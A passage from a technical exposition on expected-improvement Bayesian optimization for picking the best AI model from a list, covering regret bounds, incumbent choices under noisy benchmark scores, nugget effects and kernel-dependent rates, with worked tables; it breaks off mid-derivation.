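Even on a long list, a bound based on MIU is useful only if the tests reduce uncertainty about nearly every candidate. If the evaluator can test only a small fraction of 10,000 dissimilar candidates, the next one may still have a standard deviation close to 1, and MIU then grows by almost 1 with each test. Wüthrich and colleagues similarly point out that while most of the list is unexplored, the information gain γ_T grows in proportion to T, so the usual bound on average regret does not fall.

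They ask instead how much of the best possible score the evaluator can expect to secure. Their tests are exact, and the scores of n candidates are draws from a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero. For n ≥ T ≥ 500,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x^*)]-\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{t\le T}f(x_t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x^*)]}\;\le\;1-\Big(1-T^{-\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log T-\log\!\big(3\log^{3/2}T\big)}{\log n}}$$

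The left side is the expected simple regret as a share of the expected best score. The right side contains only the number of tests and the number of candidates, with no R and no hidden constant. The bound holds for any covariance matrix.

The bound applies to a close variant of EI that Wüthrich and colleagues call EI2. For each candidate, EI2 calculates the expected rise in the highest score found and the expected fall in the lowest, then tests the candidate with the largest value of either. A similar variant of the upper confidence bound rule has the same guarantee. For ordinary EI, Wüthrich and colleagues could prove only a bound twice as high. The table gives the share of the expected best score that each bound guarantees, calculated from the formula.

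| Candidates | Tests | Share guaranteed for EI2 | Share guaranteed for ordinary EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 51% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 42% | nothing |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 67% | 34% |
| 10²⁰ | 1,000,000 | 43% | nothing |

The last row is an example from Wüthrich and colleagues, who put the share at roughly 40%. The evaluator tests one candidate in a hundred trillion and finds, on average, a score more than 40% as high as the expected best.

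"Zero" here means the common prior mean, so the guarantee concerns how far a score lies above that mean. Suppose 10,000 candidates each have an expected score of 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If their scores are independent, the best candidate is expected to score about 58%. The guarantee is that the best score found in 500 tests will average at least 36%, although testing any 500 of these candidates would give an average best score of about 50%.

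The first row of the table also shows how loose the formula can be. An evaluator who tests all 500 candidates has no regret, but the formula guarantees only half of the best score.

For very large numbers of tests and candidates, the bound approaches 1 − √(log T / log n). No rule can guarantee less regret for every covariance matrix, because even the best strategy does no better when the candidates are independent. In that case, securing half of the expected best score takes about n^(1/4) tests, and securing a fifth takes about n^(1/25).

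Random testing does not have this guarantee, even though the covariance matrix doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose one of 10,000 candidates has an uncertain score and the others are known to score zero. A random choice of 500 tests includes the uncertain candidate 5% of the time. EI2 tests it at the first opportunity, because no other candidate could improve on the results so far. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that for every rule that ignores the prior, there is a case like this in which its regret is at least (1 − T/n) times the expected best score.

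Their proof doesn't need R because it works with averages over the Gaussian process. It compares the expected gain from the next test with the expected gain from learning every remaining score at once. For normally distributed scores, the gain from learning them all can be larger only by an amount that depends on log n. Each test therefore closes at least a fixed fraction of the expected distance to a target slightly below the optimum, so the distance shrinks exponentially. The proof tracks the range between the highest and lowest scores found, which is why EI2 also looks for low scores.

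Looking for low scores wastes tests if the evaluator only wants the best model, so ordinary EI should do at least as well as EI2. Wüthrich and colleagues checked this on simulated scores drawn from the statistical model, with lists of 100 to 1,000 candidates. To reach a given regret, ordinary EI usually needed the same number of tests as EI2 or up to a third fewer. In one setting it needed 6% more, which may be due to chance. They believe the doubled bound for ordinary EI comes from a weakness in the proof, but nobody has shown this in the general case.

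These bounds are of little direct use to an evaluator of AI models. They hold only from 500 tests onward, are stated in tests rather than hours or dollars, and assume one test at a time. They also require all candidates to have the same prior mean, whereas an evaluator usually has reason to expect some models to do better than others. Wüthrich and colleagues say that the results have "little direct practical relevance" and are meant to explain how regret depends on the number of tests and the size of the list. To handle noise, they suggest testing each candidate several times and using the average. This changes the dependence on T only by a logarithmic factor, but they call the repeated testing impractical.

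## What does noise in the scores do to the rule and to its guarantee?

A model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.80 will rarely score exactly 0.80 on a benchmark of 200 questions. The standard error of its score is √(0.80 × 0.20/200), or 0.028, so about one score in three will be off by more than 2.8 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point requires 1,600 questions.

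Repeating a test with the same 200 questions averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. Reducing that error too requires new questions in each run. The theorems below assume that the errors in different tests are independent.

When scores are noisy, a tested candidate's true score stays uncertain, so its EI stays positive and the rule may test it again. The evaluator also doesn't know the best true score found so far, so it is unclear which number to use as the incumbent.

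### Three incumbents

Wang and colleagues compare three common choices:

- the best observed score, which is the highest raw result so far
- the best tested mean, which is the highest posterior mean among tested candidates
- the best overall mean, which is the highest posterior mean among all candidates, tested or not

The best observed score equals the highest posterior mean among tested candidates when tests are exact, but the two differ when tests are noisy. Suppose the incumbent score of 0.80 in the earlier example with candidates A, B and C came from testing a candidate D on 200 questions. If the evaluator had expected D to score 0.75 before the test, with a standard deviation of 0.05, D's posterior mean is 0.788 and its posterior standard deviation is 0.025. A has the highest posterior mean of all the candidates, at 0.82.

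| Candidate | EI over the best observed score, 0.80 | EI over the best tested mean, 0.788 | EI over the best overall mean, 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0217 | 0.0326 | 0.0080 |
| B | 0.0229 | 0.0281 | 0.0158 |
| C | 0.0083 | 0.0104 | 0.0056 |
| D, tested again | 0.0049 | 0.0098 | 0.0011 |

The rule tests A first if the incumbent is the best mean among tested models, and B first if it is either of the others. Using the best mean among all models makes sense if the evaluator is willing to recommend A without testing it, because a test of A then helps only if the result is surprising.

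Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization*, describe a cautious incumbent by Picheny and colleagues, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each tested candidate's mean. Hu, Wang and colleagues instead add a margin of bη/√n to each candidate's average score, where n is the number of times the evaluator has tested it and b grows very slowly with the budget. After a single test of D, the cautious incumbent can be 0.756, while the one with the added margin is 0.852 for a budget of 500 tests, almost ten points higher.

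Whichever incumbent is used, the EI formula also values a test as if it revealed the true score, but a noisy test gives only partial information about it. Huang and colleagues proposed in 2006 to reduce a candidate's EI when the noise is large compared with the remaining uncertainty.

### One lucky score

Suppose the best candidate has a true score of 0.84, and another candidate, with a true score of 0.82, scores 0.87 because of noise. An error this large has about a 4% chance of occurring in a single test. The best observed score is now higher than every true score, and it can never fall, because it is the maximum of past results.

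Suppose that after more tests a strong candidate has a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and a weak one has a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the incumbent is 0.87, the weak candidate's EI is 47 times the strong one's, so the rule tests the weak one. If the incumbent is instead the best posterior mean, 0.83, the strong candidate's EI is 16 times the weak one's.

The ratio Φ(z)/φ(z) compares how strongly EI responds to the mean and to the standard deviation. It is 0.66 at z = −1, 0.24 at z = −4 and 0.10 at z = −10. If the incumbent stays above the estimated scores while tests shrink the standard deviations, z keeps falling and the estimated scores matter less. The rule therefore moves towards pure exploration, which means testing the model whose score is most uncertain, even if its estimated score is low.

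Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why the rule may not be no-regret when it uses the best observed score. The cumulative regret of pure exploration grows in proportion to the number of tests. For the upper confidence bound rule, which is no-regret, the corresponding ratio falls only as 1/√(log t). Their argument is a conjecture, and they have not proved that the rule fails.

It is common for a noisy score to exceed every true score. Each test of the best candidate has a 50% chance of giving a score above the candidate's true score, so after five tests there is a 97% chance that at least one has.

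### Proofs for altered versions of the rule

Until 2025, every regret proof for noisy scores was for a modified version of the rule. Wang and de Freitas published the first proof in 2014, and Nguyen and colleagues published another in 2017. Hu and colleagues later proposed versions of their own, as did Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues in *Regret Bounds for Expected Improvement Algorithms in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2022). The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

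| Work | Incumbent | Change to the rule | Bound | Regret of which candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and de Freitas | Best overall mean | Extra parameters, with known limits on the kernel's settings | γ_T^(3/2)·√T | Tested |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Best observed score | Stops when EI becomes too small | γ_T·√T | Tested |
| Tran-The and colleagues | Best tested mean | Multiplies every standard deviation by a growing factor | γ_T·√T | Recommended |
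| Hu and colleagues | Average score plus a margin | Starts with a grid and skips tests that risk too much | √T, for one very smooth kernel | Tested |

Nguyen and colleagues stop the search when EI falls below a small number κ. The constant in their bound becomes very large as κ approaches zero, yet κ has to be small for the rule to work well. Wang and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the search has found a good candidate when it stops. Tran-The and colleagues found an error in the proof. One step sums each candidate's remaining uncertainty some time after its own test, and the usual argument from information gain does not cover that sum. They handle this sum using the fact that a posterior standard deviation never rises as results come in.

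Their own rule multiplies each standard deviation by √(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For δ = 0.05 and the information from two noisy tests of the o4-mini settings, the factor is about 2.2. With that factor and an incumbent of 0.788, the rule ranks the candidates B, C, A, whereas the unaltered rule ranks them A, B, C. In their experiments on four test functions, the altered rule performed about as well as ordinary EI.

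They also count regret differently, by adding up the shortfall of the candidate the evaluator would recommend after each test. In the earlier example with four tests, the tested candidates' shortfalls total 71.9 points, and the recommended candidates' total 46.4. The total for recommended candidates is closer to what an evaluator cares about, but a bound on it does not imply that the rule is no-regret in the usual sense.

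Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid tests of bad candidates. Their rule compares the possible gain from a test with the possible loss. If the new candidate beats the incumbent, all the remaining tests can benefit, but if it falls short, the loss occurs only once. With N − n tests left, the rule therefore considers a candidate only if

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a-f(x),\,0)\big]}{N-n}$$

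where a is the incumbent. If no candidate passes, the rule tests the most promising known one again. With an incumbent of 0.80, C has an EI of 0.0083 and an expected shortfall of 0.108, so it qualifies only if at least 14 tests remain. B qualifies with two.

This caution suits a company that tests recommendation systems on its customers, but an evaluator who cares only about the final choice would lose useful information by skipping C.

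### The result for the unmodified rule

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues proved bounds for ordinary EI with noisy tests, under the Bayesian assumption. With the best overall mean as the incumbent, the cumulative regret is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\max\Big\{\,T^{\frac{1+\alpha}{2}}\sqrt{\gamma_T\log T}\,,\;\; T^{\,1-\frac{\alpha}{2}}\Big\}$$

Here α can be any number between 0 and 1, chosen to make the bound small. It appears only in the proof, so the evaluator never has to set it. With the best tested mean, the bound is at most a factor of √(log T) larger. In both cases the rule is no-regret for the kernels analyzed.

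The guarantee is weaker than the one for the upper confidence bound rule. For a very smooth kernel, the bound on average regret falls as T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 16 times as many tests. The bound for the upper confidence bound rule falls as T^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as many.

When the rule measures improvement from the best observed score, Wang and colleagues could prove only that either cumulative regret grows more slowly than T or the "noisy simple regret" has an upper bound that falls as √(γ_T log T/T). Noisy simple regret is the best true score minus the best observed score.

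The second outcome is less reassuring than it seems. In the example with the lucky score, the noisy simple regret is 0.84 − 0.87 = −0.03, which is below any positive limit. Yet the candidate that scored 0.87 is two points worse than the best, and the evaluator could not tell this from the bound. When the noise is low, a high observed score is better evidence of a good candidate, and Wang and colleagues think the guarantee may then be good enough in practice.

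### How the proof works

The proof measures scores in units of the prior standard deviation. Let a be the best overall mean, x_t the tested candidate and x* the best one. The regret of one test has three parts:

$$f(x^*)-f(x_t)=\big[f(x^*)-a\big]+\big[a-\mu(x_t)\big]+\big[\mu(x_t)-f(x_t)\big]$$

The last part is an error in the posterior mean. With high probability it is at most b_tσ(x_t), where b_t grows as √(log t).

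For the part with x*, the true improvement f(x*) − a exceeds the EI of x* by at most a multiple of b_tσ(x*). The EI of x* is at most that of x_t, because x_t had the highest EI. The EI of x_t is at most 0.4σ(x_t), because no mean is above a.

The middle part is harder, because the rule might choose a candidate whose mean is far below the incumbent. The proof shows that it can't be too far below. Some candidate has a mean of exactly a, so its EI is 0.4 times its standard deviation. With noise, that standard deviation cannot reach zero. Even if all t − 1 earlier tests had been of this one candidate, it would still be η/√(t − 1 + η²). The tested candidate's EI is at least 0.4 times this number, and working backwards through the EI formula gives

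$$a-\mu(x_t)\;\le\;\sigma(x_t)\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{t-1+\eta^2}{\eta^2}}$$

apart from a constant inside the logarithm. With 200 questions and a prior standard deviation of 10 points, η is 0.28. The hundredth test then cannot go to a candidate whose mean is more than 2.7 standard deviations below the incumbent.

This argument fails if the incumbent is the best observed score. After a lucky score, every candidate's mean may be far below a, so every EI can be tiny.

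The regret of one test is now at most a multiple of σ(x_t) plus a multiple of σ(x*). The σ(x*) term must be removed because nobody knows how quickly the rule reduces its uncertainty about a candidate it has not identified. Wang and colleagues remove it by contradiction. Suppose the regret of a test is large and x* is more uncertain than x_t. Then x* probably also has a much higher mean than x_t, so it would have the higher EI and the rule would have tested it instead. So when the regret is large, σ(x*) is probably no larger than σ(x_t), and σ(x_t) can replace it in the bound.

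The bound is weaker than the one for upper confidence bounds because the step only probably holds. At test t, it fails with probability up to about t^(−α/2), and a failure can add a constant amount of regret. Over T tests, this gives the term T^(1−α/2). A larger α makes failures rarer but also increases the multiplier on σ(x_t), which grows as t^(α/2), so the best α balances these two effects.

When a is the best mean among the tested candidates, an untested candidate's mean can be above it, which adds a term to the bound. This term stays small in total because testing such a candidate tends to raise a, the level that later candidates have to beat.

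### Why the proof needs the Bayesian assumption

The contradiction step requires an error limit for only one candidate at one moment, and it works even if that limit has a fairly high chance of failing. Under the Bayesian assumption, a candidate's true score has a normal distribution around its posterior mean, so the limit can be as small as √(α log t) standard deviations.

For a fixed function and noisy tests, only the larger limit of order √γ_t is available. It covers all candidates and all tests at once, and accepting more failures in the proof cannot make it smaller. With this limit, the multiple of σ(x_t) would be so large that the regret bound would no longer grow more slowly than T. Wang and colleagues leave this case open.

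The assumption is strong for AI models, because an evaluator who estimates the kernel from a few earlier tasks cannot be sure the estimate is right.

### Where the noise level enters the bound

The last step adds up σ(x_t) over all tests. By the formula in the previous section, a test of a candidate with standard deviation σ yields ½ ln(1 + σ²/η²) units of information. When σ is at most 1, this is at least ½σ² ln(1 + η⁻²). The total information is at most γ_T, which limits the sum of the variances and therefore also the sum of the standard deviations:

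$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\ln(1+\eta^{-2})}\;T\,\gamma_T}$$

The noise level therefore appears in the fraction 2/ln(1 + η⁻²), the information gain γ_T and the logarithm in the limit on a − μ(x_t). The table gives all three for ten candidates, each tested once, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair.

| η | 2/ln(1 + η⁻²) | γ_T | Limit on the sum of standard deviations | Square root of the logarithm at the tenth test |
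|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 14.2 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 36.8 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 59.8 | 9.3 | 4.0 |

Less noise makes the tests more informative but the bound worse. As η shrinks, the fraction falls and γ_T rises. These changes partly cancel, and the limit on the sum moves closer to 10, the value for ten unrelated candidates. The bound gradually loses the benefit of similarity, although the benefit itself remains. For exact tests of the same ten candidates, Yu and colleagues' MIU gives a limit of 4.2. The logarithm has no such cancellation and goes to infinity. The argument fails at η = 0, so exact tests need a separate proof.

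Even when scores are exact, much software adds a small number ε, called a nugget, to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, as if the scores had a little noise. Without the nugget, rounding errors can make the matrix impossible to invert reliably. *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical values from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

They prove that EI with exact scores and a fixed nugget is no-regret for common kernels, with cumulative regret at most of order √(Tγ_T log T). The nugget takes the place of η² in the formulas above, so a tested candidate never has a standard deviation of zero. The proof makes the frequentist assumption and relies on Bull's result for exact scores, which limits the prediction error to B posterior standard deviations. This limit still holds with a nugget and does not grow with the number of tests.

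Without a nugget, we don't know whether the rule is no-regret on a continuous range of candidates. The best candidate may already have been tested, and its standard deviation and EI are then zero, so there is no lower limit on the EI of the next choice. The rule then has to test something else, and each such test can add regret. This matters little to an evaluator with a short list, who can stop and recommend the best candidate.

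The bound with a nugget contains the large ratio τ(B)/τ(−B), which also appears in the theorem for time-integrated regret. For the ten correlated candidates with B = 2 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 6,300, although the total regret over ten tests cannot exceed 40.

The bound suggests that the nugget should be neither too small nor too large, but experiments support this only in part. On five standard test functions, a nugget of 10⁻⁴ appeared to give the lowest regret on three. On random two-dimensional functions with a very smooth kernel, smaller nuggets gave lower regret. After 200 tests, the average regret was 0.040 with a nugget of 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.097 with 10⁻⁴. With a rougher kernel, the size of the nugget made almost no difference.

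### Experiments with the three incumbents

Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the three incumbents on six standard test functions of two to six variables. They scaled each function to a standard deviation of 1 and used noise levels η of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Each run began with ten tests per variable, followed by 500 tests chosen by EI. They ran every combination 100 times.

The average regret per test approached zero on most functions when either posterior mean was the incumbent. The best observed score did about as well at the lowest noise level but fell behind as noise increased, especially on the more complex functions. On one function of four variables with η = 0.1, the best observed score was, on average, already past the true optimum after the 40 initial tests. Picheny and colleagues also found in an earlier benchmark that the best observed score did relatively poorly with noisy tests.

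Model evaluation is often noisier than any of these experiments. With a prior standard deviation of 10 points, η is 0.28 for 200 questions and 0.8 for the 33 web tasks described earlier. The case against using the best observed score is probably stronger at these noise levels. But the problem has less time to develop when an evaluator runs only a dozen tests than in a search with 500.

Wang and colleagues recommend using the highest posterior mean among the tested points. The highest posterior mean over all points has a slightly better bound, but on a continuous range, finding it requires an extra search before each test. With a list of twelve models, this search is unnecessary because the evaluator already has all twelve means. The choice can then depend on whether an untested model is an acceptable recommendation.

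### Unrelated candidates tested many times

If the candidates' scores are unrelated, the evaluator has to test each of them, some repeatedly. Ryzhov (2016) studied this case in *On the Convergence Rates of Expected Improvement Methods*, with independent normal results and a known noise level. In the long run, variants of EI divide the tests in essentially the same way as optimal computing budget allocation, an established method that is close to optimal for picking the best of several options.

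A rough calculation shows how ordinary EI divides them when the incumbent is the best tested mean. After n tests, a candidate's standard deviation is about η/√n. The leading candidate's mean equals the incumbent, so its EI is about 0.4η/√n and falls slowly as n grows. A weaker candidate with a gap of Δ to the leader has an EI that falls much faster, roughly as exp(−nΔ²/2η²). The rule keeps the two about equal, so after T tests the weaker candidate has had about

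$$n \approx \frac{\eta^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln T$$

tests. Take three candidates with true scores of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.78, each test consisting of 200 new questions. After 1,000 tests, the formula gives about 14 tests for the second candidate and one or two for the third. The leader gets all the rest. The two weaker candidates share their tests in a ratio of 9 to 1, the inverse of their squared gaps, as they would under optimal computing budget allocation. That method would give the second candidate almost as many tests as the leader, though.

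Concentrating on the leader keeps cumulative regret low, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that low cumulative regret conflicts with low simple regret. In *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm*, Qin and colleagues (2017) study EI as a way to identify the best of a finite set of candidates, and say it is widely known to be too greedy.

*Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) proves regret bounds for ReMax, a rule that also uses expected improvement but in a different way. ReMax chooses the probability of drawing each candidate to maximize the expected score of the best of M random draws, then uses those probabilities to pick the next test. At the optimum, every candidate with a positive probability has the same expected improvement over the best of the other M − 1 draws.

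Ordinary EI compares a candidate with a fixed incumbent from past tests, whereas ReMax compares it with other candidates whose scores are also uncertain, so the two rules can choose differently. If only A and B are available and M is 2, ReMax tests A with probability 77% and B with probability 23%, while ordinary EI with an incumbent of 0.80 always picks B. The bounds for ReMax therefore do not carry over to ordinary EI. Tong and colleagues note that Ryzhov's analysis implies sublinear regret for ordinary EI, but with weaker guarantees than other popular rules.

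For a given list of K unrelated candidates with normal noise, ReMax's expected cumulative regret is provably at most of order √((M − 1)KT log T). If all the true scores differ, the regret eventually grows only as log T, and for M = 2 it matches the lowest rate that any consistently good rule can achieve.

The square root in the first bound comes from the time ReMax needs to recover after underestimating the best candidate. Recovery is slowest when several weaker candidates are equally good. Each still has a fair chance of beating the others, so ReMax keeps testing them instead of running tests that could correct its estimate of the best one. In simulations, a larger M reduced the regret from underestimating the best candidate but did not always reduce total regret.

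## How does the assumed similarity between models change the bound?

The bounds for noisy tests contain the maximum information gain γ_T, and the kernel determines how fast γ_T grows. Most published growth rates apply to candidates that differ in d numerical settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and to kernels that depend only on the distance r between two candidates. A list of AI models has no natural distance between its entries, so the evaluator has to get the similarities from another source and work out γ_T for that list.

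### Two common kernels

For scores with a prior variance of 1, the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels are

$$k_{\mathrm{SE}}(r)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),\qquad k_{\mathrm{Mat}}(r)=\frac{2^{1-\nu}}{\Gamma(\nu)}\Big(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,r}{\ell}\Big)^{\nu}K_\nu\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,r}{\ell}\Big)$$

The length scale ℓ is the distance over which the correlation fades. Γ is the gamma function and K_ν is a modified Bessel function. The smoothness parameter ν controls how jagged the scores can be. Bull notes that a function drawn from the process has continuous derivatives of every order below ν. With ν = 5/2, a common choice, the formula simplifies to (1 + s + s²/3)e^(−s), where s = √5·r/ℓ. As ν goes to infinity, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel.

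The kernels differ most at short distances. For two candidates a tenth of a length scale apart, the correlation is 0.995 under the squared-exponential kernel, 0.992 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and 0.905 with ν = 1/2. An exact test of one candidate therefore leaves the other with 10%, 13% and 43% of its prior standard deviation, respectively.

### How fast the information grows

For the squared-exponential kernel, γ_T grows at most as (log T)^(d+1). For the Matérn kernel, it grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. Takeno and Iwazaki warn that the usual proof of the Matérn rate has a flaw, but correcting it adds only a logarithmic factor.

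We can roughly derive the Matérn exponent by dividing the space of settings into m equal cells, each about m^(−1/d) wide with T/m tests. Within a cell, a smooth curve fitted to the scores has an error of about m^(−ν/d). Smaller cells help only while this error exceeds the noise left after averaging T/m tests, which is about √(m/T). The two are equal when m = T^(d/(2ν+d)), and γ_T is roughly this number of cells. With ν = 5/2 and 1,000 tests, that is about 7 cells for two settings and 70 for eight, ignoring constants.

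### The exponents for expected improvement

For noisy scores drawn from the Gaussian process, Wang and colleagues bound the cumulative regret of EI by order T^(3/4) with the squared-exponential kernel and T^((3ν+2d)/(4ν+2d)) with the Matérn kernel, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The table gives the exponent of T in this and other bounds for noisy tests.

| Cumulative regret | Assumption about the scores | Squared exponential | Matérn 5/2, d = 2 | Matérn 5/2, d = 8 |
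|---|---|---|---|---|
| EI | Drawn from the process | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Upper confidence bound | Drawn from the process | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling, standard proofs | Fixed function | 0.50 | 0.79 | above 1 |
| Lower limit for every rule | Fixed function | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

An exponent above 1 gives no guarantee, because regret can never grow faster than T.

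EI's exponent is always halfway between 1 and the exponent of the upper confidence bound rule in the second row, so the bound on EI's average regret falls only as the square root of the other rule's bound. With two settings, halving the bound on average regret takes 7 times as many tests for the upper confidence bound rule and 48 times as many for EI. With eight settings, it takes 37 times as many for the upper confidence bound rule and about 1,350 times as many for EI.

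The bound in the second row may not be the best possible. Iwazaki (2025) proved a rate of √T, up to logarithmic factors, for Matérn kernels with ν > 2 and 2ν + d ≤ ν² in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*. With ν = 5/2, this condition holds only for d = 1, and with eight settings (d = 8), ν must be at least 4. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) develops the argument further for Thompson sampling and includes a lemma that also applies to upper confidence bounds.

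The bound improves because a good rule soon tests mostly near the optimum, while γ_T is calculated for the most informative tests, which are spread over the whole space. T tests of the same candidate would yield only ½ ln(1 + T/η²) of information. In a one-dimensional example of Iwazaki's, the information collected by the upper confidence bound rule roughly followed this curve after about 30 tests.

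### What no rule can beat

The last row of the table comes from *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017). The paper considers a function that is almost flat except for one peak of height 2ε, which could be in any of M places. To make a recommendation within ε of the optimum, the evaluator has to find the peak.

A narrow peak has a large norm, so the limit B on the norm determines how narrow the peak can be. For the Matérn kernel, this allows about (B/ε)^(d/ν) places. Telling a peak of height ε from noise takes about η²/ε² tests in each place, so the total is at least of order

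$$T \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\eta^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac{B}{\epsilon}\Big)^{d/\nu}$$

Solving for ε and multiplying by T gives a cumulative regret of at least order T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)).

These limits are for the worst fixed function of bounded norm, so they don't apply to the EI bound in the same table, which is for functions drawn at random from the process. Such a draw is very unlikely to be flat except for one isolated peak. For ν = 4 and d = 8, Scarlett and colleagues' lower limit for the worst function is T^0.75, while Iwazaki proved an upper bound of about √T for random draws.

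### Is the gap in the rule or in the proof?

For fixed functions, the standard proof for upper confidence bounds gives a bound that is looser by a factor of √γ_T because the choice of tests depends on earlier noise. A candidate with a lucky score gets more tests, so the errors are not independent of which candidates the evaluator tested. The proof uses a wider confidence interval to account for this.

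Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Improved Regret Bounds in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise*, claimed to remove the extra factor without changing the rule. However, Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, found that a step in the proof wrongly treats the weights on past scores as independent of the noise.

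The rule itself seems to cause part of the problem. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) describes a theorem by Wang and Zhang that, for the Matérn kernel, a growing multiple of the standard deviation makes worst-case regret larger than necessary. The theorem assumes that, with some fixed probability, all prediction errors stay below a fixed fraction of that multiple. If the squared multiple grows at the same rate as γ_T, then for ν = 5/2 and d = 2 the regret is at least of order T^0.74. The standard proof gives T^0.79, so a better proof could close only part of the gap to 0.64.

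In October 2026, Takeno and colleagues closed the gap by changing the rule. Their method, data thinning, turns each score y into two. The evaluator draws a random number ξ with the same variance as the noise and records y + ξ and y − ξ. If the noise is normal, the errors in these two numbers are independent, though each has twice the variance of the original. The evaluator uses one set to choose tests and the other to judge candidates. The errors in the second set are independent of the choices, so that set allows a narrower interval.

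With this change, simple regret is at most of order √(γ_T log(nT)/T) for n candidates. A version that also eliminates weak candidates in rounds achieves cumulative regret matching the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. The experiments, on a grid of 4,096 points, showed no clear practical gain over the ordinary upper confidence bound rule. Both rules beat non-adaptive methods when the prior mean already indicated a good region.

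For EI, the gap exists even with the squared-exponential kernel, for which γ_T is only logarithmic. It comes from the step that can fail in Wang and colleagues' proof, which adds a constant amount of regret each time it fails. Even if Iwazaki's argument about concentrated tests carried over to EI, that step would still leave the exponent at 3/4. This suggests that the gap is due to the proof, but no lower bound for EI settles whether EI itself is slower. For a fixed function with noisy scores, it isn't known whether ordinary EI is no-regret.

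### Exact scores

Regret can fall much faster without noise. After T well-spread tests, the gaps between tested points are about T^(−1/d) wide, and the uncertainty inside them is about T^(−ν/d). Bull proved that no rule can guarantee that simple regret falls faster than T^(−ν/d) for every function of bounded norm. For EI, Bull proved this rate only up to ν = 1. For smoother functions, the proven rate stays at T^(−1/d).

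| Exact scores, Matérn 5/2 | d = 2 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regret, best possible | T^(−1.25) | T^(−0.31) |
| Simple regret, EI | T^(−0.50) | T^(−0.13) |
| Simple regret, EI with some random tests | T^(−1.25) | T^(−0.31) |
| Simple regret, upper confidence bound | T^(−1.25) | T^(−0.31) |
| Cumulative regret, EI with a nugget | T^0.64 | T^0.81 |
| Cumulative regret, upper confidence bound | constant | T^0.69 |

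The third row is Bull's modification of EI, which chooses a test at random with a small fixed probability, such as 1% or 10%. EI finds the optimum without these random tests, but they ensure that no region stays poorly covered. They also make cumulative regret grow in proportion to T, since a fixed share of tests goes to arbitrary candidates.

EI may not need this help. *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* (2025) studies a version of EI for problems where candidates must also meet a constraint. It obtains the same rates as Bull, which stop improving beyond ν = 1, but attributes this to limits of the analysis and reports that better rates are possible.

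A good worst-case rate also doesn't guarantee a good rule. An evaluator who tests evenly spaced points chosen in advance achieves the best possible simple-regret rate. Bull expects any sensible adaptive rule to beat this method in practice, and suggests that the time taken to get near the optimum might be a better measure.

The last row, for cumulative regret, comes from *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret*. The regret is at most 2B times the sum of the posterior standard deviations at the tested points. If these deviations shrink as t^(−ν/d), their sum stays finite when ν is larger than d and grows as T^((d−ν)/d) when ν is smaller than d. The squared-exponential kernel also gives constant regret.

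Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a weaker bound for EI with a nugget because its proof treats the nugget as if it were noise. The bound therefore has the same exponents as those for noisy upper confidence bounds.

### Kernels for a list of models

On a finite list, the kernel is just a table of covariances. There are several ways to fill it in:

- Earlier scores: the evaluator calculates how the models' scores varied together across past tasks.
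- Model features: the evaluator describes each model by numbers such as its size or reasoning budget, and applies a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel to them. Each extra feature then adds to d.
- Hidden factors: the evaluator assumes that a few unobserved abilities determine all the scores, and estimates how much each model's score depends on each ability.

Filling in the table by intuition is risky because the entries have to be consistent with one another. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.62.

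To see how much similarity matters, take 20 models with a prior variance of 1, noise of η = 1 and 1,000 tests. If the models are unrelated, n_i tests of model i yield ½ ln(1 + n_i) units of information, and the total is the sum over models. Each further test of the same model adds less, so the most informative plan tests each model 50 times:

$$\gamma_{1000}=20\times\tfrac12\ln(1+50)\approx 39$$

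Now suppose that two independent factors determine all the scores, so that model i's score is **a**_iᵀ**u**. Here **u** holds the two factors, each with variance 1, and **a**_i has length 1 so that every score still has variance 1. A standard identity for determinants reduces the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix in the definition of γ_T to a 2 × 2 matrix:

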